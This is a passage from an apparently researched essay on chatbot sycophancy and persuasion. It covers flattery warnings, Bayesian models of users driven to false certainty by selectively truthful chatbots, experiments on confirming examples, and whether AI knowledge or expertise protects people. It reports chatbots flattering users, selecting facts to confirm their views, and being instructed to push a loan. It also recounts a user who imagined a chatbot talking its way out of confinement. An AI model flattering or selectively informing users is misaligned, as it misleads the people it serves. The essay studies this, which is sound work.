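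A better explanation is that people had to do different things to heed the warnings. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against what participants already believed, so a suspicious participant could keep her opinion. But someone who suspects flattery has to give up a conclusion she likes. Marvel and Ju's warnings failed even though the conversations were about politics, which supports this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit it less well, because their study assigned policies at random and the chatbot must sometimes have argued for a policy that the participant already favoured. Comparing those participants with those who initially opposed their assigned policy would show whether the disclosure helped both groups.

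The wording of the warnings may also matter. A warning that a chatbot may agree with people "even when you are wrong" seems irrelevant to someone who is sure she is right. The political warnings gave people a reason to distrust the chatbot without doubting themselves, which was that someone had instructed it to persuade them or could do so. Chatbots often flatter people without any such instruction, and a language model has no interests of its own, as *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues. A warning could mention that the company running the chatbot may still profit when users enjoy the conversation and return, but none of the flattery banners did.

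Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence works through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Their warning banners lowered trust but did not detectably change how far people felt understood, validated and cared for. This resembles Chan and Sengupta's finding that a good impression can remain after people correct their opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept a general warning but assume that it applies to others.

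Rathje and colleagues' third experiment points to a different cause. One-sided facts caused most of the change in people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this is the cause, a warning about validation could spoil some of the enjoyment without reducing the influence of the facts. Cheng and colleagues also found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or that person's point of view. A Bayesian model described in United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* suggests that selected facts can mislead even a perfectly rational listener.

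Feelings may matter more in a quarrel with a friend, and facts more in a political discussion. No experiment described here has compared the two. If missing information is the main problem, regularly asking for objections would help the engineer more than a reminder that models flatter people.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same chatbot discuss the same subject with every participant, randomly assigning it to agree with them, disagree or present both sides. Half of each group would read the same warning. The researchers would ask for participants' views before and after the conversation, and again some days later in case the warning's effect fades faster than the flattery's. If the warning helped people resist a chatbot that disagreed with them but not one that agreed, the listener's wishes would be the most likely reason. If it helped equally in both cases,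 differences in wording and measurement would probably explain why flattery has seemed so much harder to resist.

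## What an ideally rational user could do with this knowledge

Real users get distracted, forget warnings and want to be right. Theorists can set these weaknesses aside by studying an ideally rational user, who revises her beliefs by exactly the amount Bayes' rule requires. The rule is simplest to state in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. When she learns something new, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, the probability of learning it if the claim is true divided by the probability of learning it if the claim is false. If a persuader can still influence her when she knows the persuader's strategy, the reason can't be carelessness or vanity.

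### A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

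His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. With 100 defendants, it would produce these results.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Result points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 50%, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 people. She knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

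She has not reasoned badly. If she ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone, 70 of her verdicts would be correct. When she uses it, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70 correct verdicts. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he could from a perfectly accurate investigation, and the judge is wrong no more often than she would have been without him.

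Her knowledge still limits him. If she believed that his tests were always right, he could choose one that pointed to guilt every time, and she would convict all 100 defendants. A judge who knows how the tests work can't be misled like this, because her beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. In the example, she is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages 30%. If she were 50% sure in more than 60 cases, the average would be above 30%.

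A bank could use a similar method. Suppose its chatbot runs business plans through a test that passes every sound plan and many unsound ones. The engineer could know this and still reasonably decide to borrow after her plan passes. But unlike the engineer, the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and faces a prosecutor who can't hide the result.

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested theories of this kind in the laboratory, including cases where senders must commit to a plan for what they will disclose. People generally responded to such commitments in the direction the theory predicts, but not everyone behaved as predicted.

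### A model of flattery and false belief

The Bayesian model that United Nations University described applies similar reasoning to flattery. Kartik Chandra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues published it in February 2026 in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain how long conversations can leave people certain of outlandish ideas, as happened to Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres.

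In the model, a user and a chatbot discuss a question, H, that has two possible answers. For the engineer, H might be whether dairy farms will pay for her sensors. The user starts 50% confident in each answer, and every round of conversation has the same four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that farms will pay, she says so in 70% of cases.
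2. The chatbot looks up two new facts. Each points to the right answer with probability 3/5 and to the wrong one with probability 2/5.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply most supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The number π is the sycophancy rate. One version of the chatbot can invent a fact to support the user, while a truthful version can only choose between the two real facts.

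A naive user assumes that π is zero. An informed user knows the chatbot's whole strategy, including whether it may invent things, but doesn't know π. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and learns about π and H at the same time. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident in the wrong answer within 100 rounds.

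Up to half of the naive users spiralled, depending on the sycophancy rate π. When the chatbot always invents support, its replies don't depend on the truth, so the answer a naive user ends up believing depends on which opinions she happens to voice early in the conversation. Naive users did better with the truthful chatbot, but even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1 they spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial one.

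Informed users spiralled far less often at every sycophancy rate (π). When the chatbot could invent facts, their risk was significantly above the level for an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.6 and above the risk declined, because users could quickly tell that the chatbot supported whatever they said. They discounted its replies and stayed close to 50%, so they avoided false certainty but still didn't know the answer.

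The truthful chatbot was more dangerous to informed users than the one that invented facts, and these users' risk rose with π. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when a chatbot selects true facts than when it invents facts.

### One round with a truthful but selective chatbot

Suppose farms will not pay for the sensors, but the engineer, who is 50% confident that they will, says they will. The chatbot is truthful and fully sycophantic (π = 1), so it reports a supporting fact whenever it finds one. It finds none only if both facts count against her claim.

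| | If farms will pay | If farms won't pay |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting fact | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 | 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 |
| Two contrary facts | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 |

The engineer now hears a supporting fact. If she is naive, she treats it as a random fact, which would support her with probability 0.6 if she were right and 0.4 if she were wrong. Her confidence therefore rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60%. If she knows that π is 1, she uses the first row of the table, and her confidence rises to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.64), or about 57%.

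Knowing that the chatbot always takes her side removes only about a third of the increase. That is the correct amount, because the chatbot is still somewhat more likely to find a supporting fact if farms will pay than if they won't.

If the chatbot reports a contrary fact, a naive engineer becomes 60% confident that farms won't pay. An informed one becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, confident. She knows that the chatbot would have reported a supporting fact if it had found one, so she infers that both facts were contrary. An informed user therefore gives support less weight than a naive user does, and gives criticism more. Taking two points off every rating, as the engineer did earlier, makes the same adjustment to both.

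### Why the size of the bias matters

The two users move only three points apart after one supporting fact, but the difference builds up over many rounds. Suppose the engineer keeps telling the same chatbot that farms will be profitable, when in fact they won't. In 100 rounds, she can expect to hear roughly 64 supporting facts and 36 contrary ones. The table shows what she would conclude from them if her assumption about π stayed fixed.

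| Assumed sycophancy rate | A supporting fact multiplies her odds by | A contrary fact divides her odds by | Odds after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 85,000 to 1 that farms will pay |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 4 to 1 that farms will pay |
| 1 (correct) | 1.31 | 2.25 | 132,000 to 1 that they won't |

An engineer who assumes that half of the replies are slanted avoids near-certainty but still favours the wrong answer. From the same replies, an engineer who knows the true rate reaches the right answer with great confidence. She even does better than she would with an impartial chatbot, whose facts would typically leave her with odds of about 3,300 to 1 against the wrong answer. This is because the selective chatbot examines two facts before each reply, and she can learn something about both by knowing its rule.

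In this example, a fully sycophantic chatbot does not harm a user who knows exactly how sycophantic it is. But the engineer knows only the direction of the bias, not its size.

She could try to learn how sycophantic the chatbot is from its replies, but this is hard if she voices only one opinion. She would expect support in 64% of rounds from a fully sycophantic chatbot if farms won't pay. She would expect the same percentage if farms will pay and the chatbot slants only one reply in six, since 0.6 + 0.24/6 = 0.64. However long the conversation continues, she can't tell from that percentage which explanation is right.

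She could find out by arguing the other side. If she said that farms won't pay, the fully sycophantic chatbot would support her in 84% of rounds, because it would be selecting facts that point to the right answer. Under the other explanation, she would hear support in only 44% of rounds. Users in the model voice both opinions while they are uncertain. As they grow more confident, they voice the opinion they doubt less often, and so stop making the comparison that would reveal the chatbot's sycophancy.

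### How often an informed user becomes certain of a falsehood

United Nations University summarized Chandra's result under the heading "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion". That is true of the naive user, who is rational only in the sense that she reasons correctly from a false assumption. It applies much less well to a user who has a correct model of the chatbot.

Suppose such a user has 200 conversations, each about a different claim, and half of the claims are true. She ends a conversation if she becomes 99% confident that the claim is true. Like the judge's, her final confidence must on average equal her starting confidence of 50%, so over the 200 conversations it must add up to 200 × 0.5 = 100. She can therefore reach 99% in at most 101 of them, since 101 × 0.99 is about 100. If her model is correct, about 1% of the claims she is 99% sure of are false, which is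 about one of the 101. Since 100 of the 200 claims are false, she becomes 99% sure of at most about one false claim in every 99.

The general result is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. Let L be the probability of all the replies so far if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false. L starts at 1, and for a user who starts with even odds it always equals her current odds. Ville's inequality gives

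P(L ever reaches 99, if the claim is false) ≤ 1/99.

*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) compares such quantities to the money of a gambler who starts with $1, bets at fair odds and never risks more than he has. His chance of ever holding $99 is at most 1/99, because otherwise he could make money on average from fair bets. When the claim is false, L changes in the same way as the gambler's money.

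The limit holds even if the user keeps talking until she is convinced. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, proves a closely related result and notes that it doesn't depend on the rule for stopping. Someone who resolved to stop only when the evidence strongly favoured a falsehood would probably never get to stop.

An impartial chatbot can also mislead people by chance. Each fact it reports multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so she needs 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the wrong answer. The probability that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. This is close to the limit of 1/99, or about 1.0%, so sycophancy adds little to the risk for informed users on average.

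That average is over the values of π that the user initially considered possible. The risk can exceed 1/99 at some sycophancy rates if it is lower at others, which is how Chandra's informed users could have a raised risk between 0.1 and 0.5. The same distinction arises when statisticians compare versions of a website. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of methods for doing this, explains that the limit on false alarms holds whenever a change has no effect. The limit on missed effects holds only on average over the effect sizes the researcher expected.

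The average risk still limits how high the risk can be in the exceptions. Chandra's informed users treated all sycophancy rates (π) as equally likely, and the range from 0.1 to 0.5 covers 40% of those rates. Even if no one spiralled outside that range, the average risk within it could be at most (1/99)/0.4, or about 2.5%. Up to half of naive users spiral, so in this model knowing the chatbot's strategy removes most of the danger.

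Chandra and colleagues stress that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a good reason for developers to reduce sycophancy, but the knowledge may still be useful to an individual user.

A user who already leans towards a falsehood is less safe. If she starts 90% confident in it, her odds are 9 to 1, and the limit rises to 9/99, or about 9%. The engineer has worked on her plan for months, so she probably resembles this user more than one who starts at 50%.

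### What real users lack

Informed users in the model know the chatbot's whole strategy except for one number, and they know exactly how strong each fact is as evidence. The banners warned people about flattery but gave them none of this detail, so the banners' apparent failure doesn't contradict the model.

The protection can disappear if the user's model is wrong. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, simulated experimenters who compared the theories that a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time, when the coin was in fact fair. An experimenter who stopped only when the evidence favoured a preferred theory by 10 to 1 was almost certain to reach that point within 100,000 flips, whichever theory it was. Even when the experimenters checked only between 20 and 200 flips, they found evidence of 100 to 1 for their preferred theory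 more than half of the time.

The engineer could make a similar mistake if she considered only two possibilities, that the chatbot is impartial and that it supports whatever she says. Both would be wrong if the bank had instructed it to promote borrowing. If she then argued the other side and said that a loan was a bad idea, the chatbot would disagree, and she might wrongly take this as a sign of honesty.

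In a real conversation, the user also isn't given the facts' likelihoods. Every fact in the model is independent, but a real chatbot may present one market survey in several ways. If the engineer counted the survey as 12 separate facts, each as strong as a supporting fact in the model, she would become more than 99% confident, when one such fact justifies only 60%. She would have to trace each fact to its source to notice the repetition.

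Chatbots also respond to their own earlier replies. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the user was the main cause. The strongest influence over time was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A user who treats each reply as an independent judgement will therefore overestimate how much evidence she has.

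The sycophancy rate may also change over time. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the rate changes with the user's satisfaction, which makes delusional spirals develop faster. Earlier models also leave out the other people a user talks to, who may correct her or share her mistake.

Even in simple tasks, many people don't account for how the information they see was selected. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied how people form beliefs when a source chooses what to share based on whether it matches what they already think. A substantial fraction of participants considered only the information they saw. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Enke reported that others corrected for the selection completely. But a real conversation is much more complicated than these experiments, and nobody tells the user how the chatbot chose its facts.

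In *Everyday Econometricians* (2024), Barron, Huck and Jehiel found the same neglect in an investment game where people could learn from each other's results. The neglect did more harm when the other players were more sophisticated. If investors who choose well report mostly successes, an observer who forgets about the projects they rejected will be too optimistic about projects in general.

### An experiment with hidden rules

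*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses a user who doesn't know that a chatbot chooses examples to fit her current guess. It assumes that users choose guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is. The examples then look, on average, as the users' existing beliefs predict. If 20% of a large group start with the right guess, about 20% will have it after seeing the examples, so the group learns nothing. But each user sees her guess confirmed repeatedly and becomes more certain of it.

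They tested this with 557 people who tried to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, then did both again after each of two more sequences from an AI agent running on GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly varied how the agent chose those sequences. All the figures on finding the rule come from the 504 people who gave a final guess.

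| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the ordinary chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was instructed to praise people's thinking, 11.8% of people found the rule.

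More people left the random group than the confirming group before the final confidence rating (16.1% compared with 1.8%), which makes the differences in confidence less certain. The puzzle was also abstract and low-stakes. The experiment seems a fair test of how selection can mislead people who don't suspect it, but the researchers did not tell anyone how the chatbot chose its examples, so it can't show whether knowing would have helped.

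The theory suggests that an informed participant could have discounted examples chosen to confirm her guess. Suppose she guesses that the numbers go up by two, and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit the real rule, this would be good evidence for her guess, because under a rule like "all even" few sequences would go up by two. But a chatbot that picks examples to confirm her guess would show her 8-10-12 whether the rule was "goes up by two" or "all even". The likelihood ratio is 1, so her confidence shouldn't change.

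This reasoning would keep her from becoming overconfident, but it wouldn't reveal the rule. To find the rule, she needs a sequence that contradicts her guess, such as 2-8-14, but that sequence also fits other wrong guesses, such as "even numbers in rising order". The group that saw contradicting sequences did not find the rule significantly more often than the group that saw confirming ones (p = .143).

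## Whether people who know more about AI are harder to influence

People who build or study language models come closer than most to the informed user in the theory, although nobody outside the company that makes a commercial chatbot knows it that well. Many of these experts have also spent years learning about the models, whereas the lessons that researchers have tested lasted minutes or hours. If understanding protects people, the experts should be harder to influence than everyone else.

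### Why comparing experts with other people can mislead

People who know a lot about AI tend to differ from others in education, age, and how much they use and trust chatbots. Any of these could affect how easily a chatbot persuades them. Suppose chatbots persuade 30% of graduates and 50% of everyone else, and knowing about AI makes no difference. If 80% of the people who know a lot about AI are graduates, compared with 20% of those who know little, chatbots will persuade 34% of the first group and 46% of the second, so knowledge will seem to protect people even though the gap comes entirely from education.

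Researchers can adjust for differences such as education, but only if they have measured them. Being influenced by AI can also lead people to learn about it, as when someone reads up on language models because a chatbot once misled her.

Studies also differ in what they count as knowing about AI. Some use tests with right answers, which measure knowledge, while others use self-ratings, which also reflect confidence. Frequency of use measures a habit, and a job in AI may involve training models or only selling them. These measures can give different results. The French workshop changed what pupils did with a chatbot, but Clerc and colleagues report that it hardly changed how they rated themselves.

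Few persuasion experiments report results separately for people who know more and less about AI, which would be the best evidence on this question. In the LLMimic experiment, prior expertise did not clearly protect anyone. Cheng adjusted for familiarity with AI, but that doesn't show whether people who were more familiar with it resisted flattery better. In the contests with expert persuaders, the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the topic, but those people did not necessarily know more about AI.

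Sample size is a large part of the problem. Suppose a chatbot moves people who know little about AI by 10 points and people who know a lot by 5. The 5-point difference between the groups is half the size of a 10-point effect, so detecting it takes four times as many people. Comparing two effects is also less precise than measuring one, which multiplies the number by four again. A study of the difference would need about 16 times as many participants as a study that only had to detect a 10-point effect.

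### People who know less are often keener to use AI

Knowledge could also protect people by keeping them away from chatbots. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. When the researchers asked 301 people to predict this relationship, 64% said that those who know more about AI want to use it more, and only 17% predicted the opposite.

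In one study, undergraduates who knew more about AI were less inclined to use a chatbot for writing assignments. The 234 students took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how far they would use a chatbot for each of four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each additional right answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so ten more right answers corresponded to a rating half a point lower.

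In another study, 401 adults reported how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months, and those who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge reported more use. People who knew more about AI also tended to know more history, biology, geography and literature (a correlation of 0.51). This broader knowledge could have explained the link between AI knowledge and use, but the link remained after adjusting for it.

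The strength of the link varied widely across five studies of individuals. The reported statistics imply correlations between −0.07 and −0.32, so differences in knowledge statistically accounted for about 0.5% to 10% of the variation in willingness to use AI. Careless answers may have contributed to some of these correlations. Participants in the study of past use averaged about 1.8 on a five-point scale, where 1 meant "never". Someone who clicked at random would average 3 and do badly on the knowledge test, and so would look like a person who knew little about AI but used it more than most. Attention checks at the start should have caught some of these people, but may have missed those who lost interest later.

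Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. People with lower scores agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical" and felt more awe when they thought about AI. Yet they considered AI less capable than better-informed people did and feared its effects on humanity more. Weizenbaum expected the magic to crumble once someone explained his program, and these results suggest that knowing more about modern AI similarly reduces at least people's enthusiasm for it.

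The last study tested this explanation by varying the task. Some of the 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. Others considered tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. They all rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where higher ratings favored AI over a human. Compared with participants who got five fewer answers right on the knowledge test, those who knew more gave ratings that averaged 0.6 points lower for the first kind of task and 0.4 points higher for the second.

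A company could take advantage of this. Well-informed customers may stay away from the bank's chatbot if the bank presents it as a wise and sympathetic adviser, but they may be more willing than other customers to use it if the bank presents it as a tool for calculating how much a business can afford to borrow. The chatbot could recommend that the engineer borrow £80,000 either way.

Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI instead of teaching them about it, because such knowledge is hard to change quickly. They therefore can't show that learning about AI makes people less keen on it. They also didn't test whether AI changed anyone's mind. A person who never uses a chatbot can't be persuaded by one, but we can't tell much from her reluctance about whether it would persuade her if she did use it.

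### Who follows an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured whether people changed their answers in a study of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

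They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant changed an answer after getting advice from the AI.

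| Measure of background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (such as having read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (such as programming) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall at the end is less certain than it looks. The published coefficients show that the 16% in the bottom row is the curve's value for a combined score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At the highest actual scores, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The 16% for knowledge is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

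The combined curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and more than three quarters of participants scored lower than that. For most people, then, more background in AI goes with more willingness to change an answer on this curve. The simple averages, which do not adjust for education, country or other differences, peak at a much lower score, around that of the typical participant. It is therefore unclear how much background someone would need before relying on AI less.

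Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, because the AI was sometimes right when the participant was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with the least background in AI improved their answer about half of the times they changed it on the AI's advice, while those with the most did so nearly 70% of the time. This suggests that people with more background were better at judging when to follow the AI, not just more or less trusting of it, though the result could also reflect other differences between the groups.

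Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets knew more about AI and had used it more. When the AI was wrong in one of the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

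Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain this gap. In the researchers' statistical model, people with more background in AI were slightly more likely to follow wrong advice, not less, though this difference could easily be chance. The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The model adjusted for these scores too, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

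The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about an adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in training. The public reacted almost identically to both descriptions. Military training may have taught the cadets to ask how reliable a source is, which doesn't require knowing how AI is built. But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, so the groups differed in more than their training.

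Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include trials in which participants had agreed with the AI from the start. The public's reported total of 1,592 trials is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, not just advice they disagreed with. The 45% figure therefore can't show whether either group was too suspicious.

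### Knowledge and confidence

Knowing about AI could backfire if it makes people too sure of answers they get with AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), a team led by Aalto University in Finland asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT. They solved an average of 13.0 but believed they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

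Afterwards, participants rated their own AI literacy. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21), but did not do detectably better on the problems (a correlation of −0.06). People whose self-rating was one standard deviation above average overestimated by about 0.8 more problems than average. Self-ratings of the ability to judge AI critically and the ability to use it had no clear link with overestimation.

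Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The data don't support a claim that strong. Some people rate themselves generously on everything, so they would report both a good understanding of AI and a high score on the problems even if they had learned nothing about it. The correlation is also small, as the researchers point out. To find out whether knowledge causes the overconfidence, they would need to test what participants knew, as Tully and colleagues did.

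The average overestimate of 3.5 problems is more worrying than the small difference between people with high and low self-ratings. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers an explanation. A beginner's essay usually shows how little she knows, but with AI she can produce something that looks like an expert's work, so she can no longer judge her own ability by looking at it. The engineer may have this problem with her business plan, because the chatbot has written her a professional-looking market analysis that doesn't show whether she understands the market.

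Overestimating a score differs from being persuaded, but people who are sure their AI-assisted conclusions are right have little reason to check them. Such confidence might explain why participants in *Personalized to Persuade* who rated their AI literacy higher relied more on the chatbot, though they may just have been used to working with one.

Frequent use also means more exposure to persuasion. Suppose each conversation moves a software developer half as much as it moves other people, but she has six times as many conversations. If the effects simply added up, chatbots would influence her three times as much overall. Real effects fade and overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. But people who are harder to influence in a single conversation, which is what most experiments measure, may not be influenced less over a year.

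### When an explanation feels like understanding

Technical people might also read too much into an AI's explanations of itself. In a case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) noticed that people familiar with the technical side of computing differed from others in how understandable they found the same explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them. This was only a hint from interviews and comments, and the researchers proposed showing the same explanations to both groups to study it properly.

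Ehsan and other colleagues later compared people with and without a background in AI in *The Who in XAI*. Both groups misread the explanations by putting unwarranted faith in numbers, though to different extents and for different reasons. The study concerned people's impressions, so it doesn't show which group would have followed more bad advice.

Current chatbots often show a written account of their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before or beside their answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found that these traces made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations that the model produced after answering had the same effect. A user who knows about traces and reads one to check how the model reached its conclusion may therefore become more likely to accept a wrong answer. People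 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against the answer.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people logic problems like those in the Aalto study. Some saw only the model's answer, some read its full reasoning first, and some saw a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. People who saw the summary solved no more problems than those who saw only the answer. People seem to have overestimated their scores because they found the reasoning appealing, not because it made them trust the model more. *Explaining Too Much?* suggests that chatbots should ask users for their own reasoning first.

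These experiments did not compare experts with other people, so they don't show that technical knowledge makes the problem worse. But they help explain why feeling that one has seen inside the model is a poor reason to trust its advice. If the engineer reads the chatbot's reasoning and finds a tidy calculation that leads to an £80,000 loan, she has learned how it can argue for the loan. She could ask it for an equally detailed case against borrowing and compare the two.

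### Two people who knew how the models worked

Blake Lemoine was an engineer in the part of Google responsible for the ethical development of AI. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, one of the company's language models, to see whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient. The Washington Post reported in June 2022 that he had shared his evidence with Google, which reviewed and rejected his claims. Google put him on leave after he took his concerns outside the company, and dismissed him in July.

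Most discussion of the case has been about whether a program can be sentient, not whether it can persuade people. But the Post also reported that LaMDA had changed Lemoine's mind about one of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which says that a robot must protect its own existence. That is persuasion in the ordinary sense, though he may have had no reason to resist it on that subject.

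Lemoine said his belief that LaMDA was sentient rested on his religious convictions, so knowing how developers train a model would not have settled the question for him. Someone can accept every technical fact about next-word prediction and still disagree with colleagues about what those facts imply about minds.

The second case comes from *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong from January 2023. The author understood how language models work and had been rather condescending about them. Over several days of conversation, the author fell in love with a chatbot character and began to debate whether it was ethical to keep it confined. The author concluded that the character might have talked its way out if it had been a truly powerful AI.

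These cases are better evidence than the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who may not have known ELIZA's rules. They show that technical knowledge does not protect everyone, and one genuine case is enough to establish that. The LessWrong author also gave a first-hand account of becoming attached to the chatbot despite knowing what it was.

These two stories can't show how often knowledge fails to protect people. A newspaper will report on an engineer who thinks a chatbot is sentient but not on the many engineers who test chatbots and are unaffected, and people who feel nothing for a chatbot have little reason to write a forum post about it. We could see the same two stories whether knowledge fails for one expert in three or one in 100,000. The stories also can't show whether Lemoine or the LessWrong author would have been affected sooner, or more deeply, if they had known less.

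None of the studies described here tested how easily chatbots persuade AI researchers as a group. The LLMimic experiment had too few AI professionals to draw conclusions about them, and Conlon and Schwardmann asked scientists only to predict a chatbot's effect on other people.

A study could recruit people who train language models and engineers of similar age and education who work on something else, such as bridges. The researchers would randomly assign people within each profession to a persuasive or neutral conversation, then compare the effect of persuasion between the professions. Some topics should be unfamiliar to both groups, because an AI researcher who resists an argument about AI regulation may be relying on knowledge of the subject. The study would also need to test flattery, because someone who trains models may find a chatbot's praise for her latest paper harder to dismiss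 than its views on housing.

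## Whether trained professionals resist wrong AI advice

The best controlled evidence on experts comes from medicine. Researchers can show many doctors the same X-ray, knowing the right diagnosis, and deliberately put errors in the advice. They can also compare beginners with people who have done the same work for decades. Experiments on political persuasion can't score answers as right or wrong in this way, because a question such as whether to raise a tax has no agreed answer.

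Accepting wrong advice is related to being persuaded, because both leave people with a belief they would not otherwise have held. But the AI in these experiments usually just suggests a diagnosis. It doesn't argue for one side, and the doctor has no long-held opinion to defend. Following its advice can also be sensible. A doctor who is right in 70% of cases will do better by copying an assistant that is right in 85%, even though she also copies all its mistakes. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what would happen if the bank's chatbot got the engineer's figures wrong than of what would happen when it tried to sell her a loan.

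Knowing about AI might help a doctor resist its wrong advice, for example because she expects language models to sound fluent even when they are wrong. Knowing the subject, such as what an early tumour looks like, might also help.

### Doctors with training in AI

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference works.

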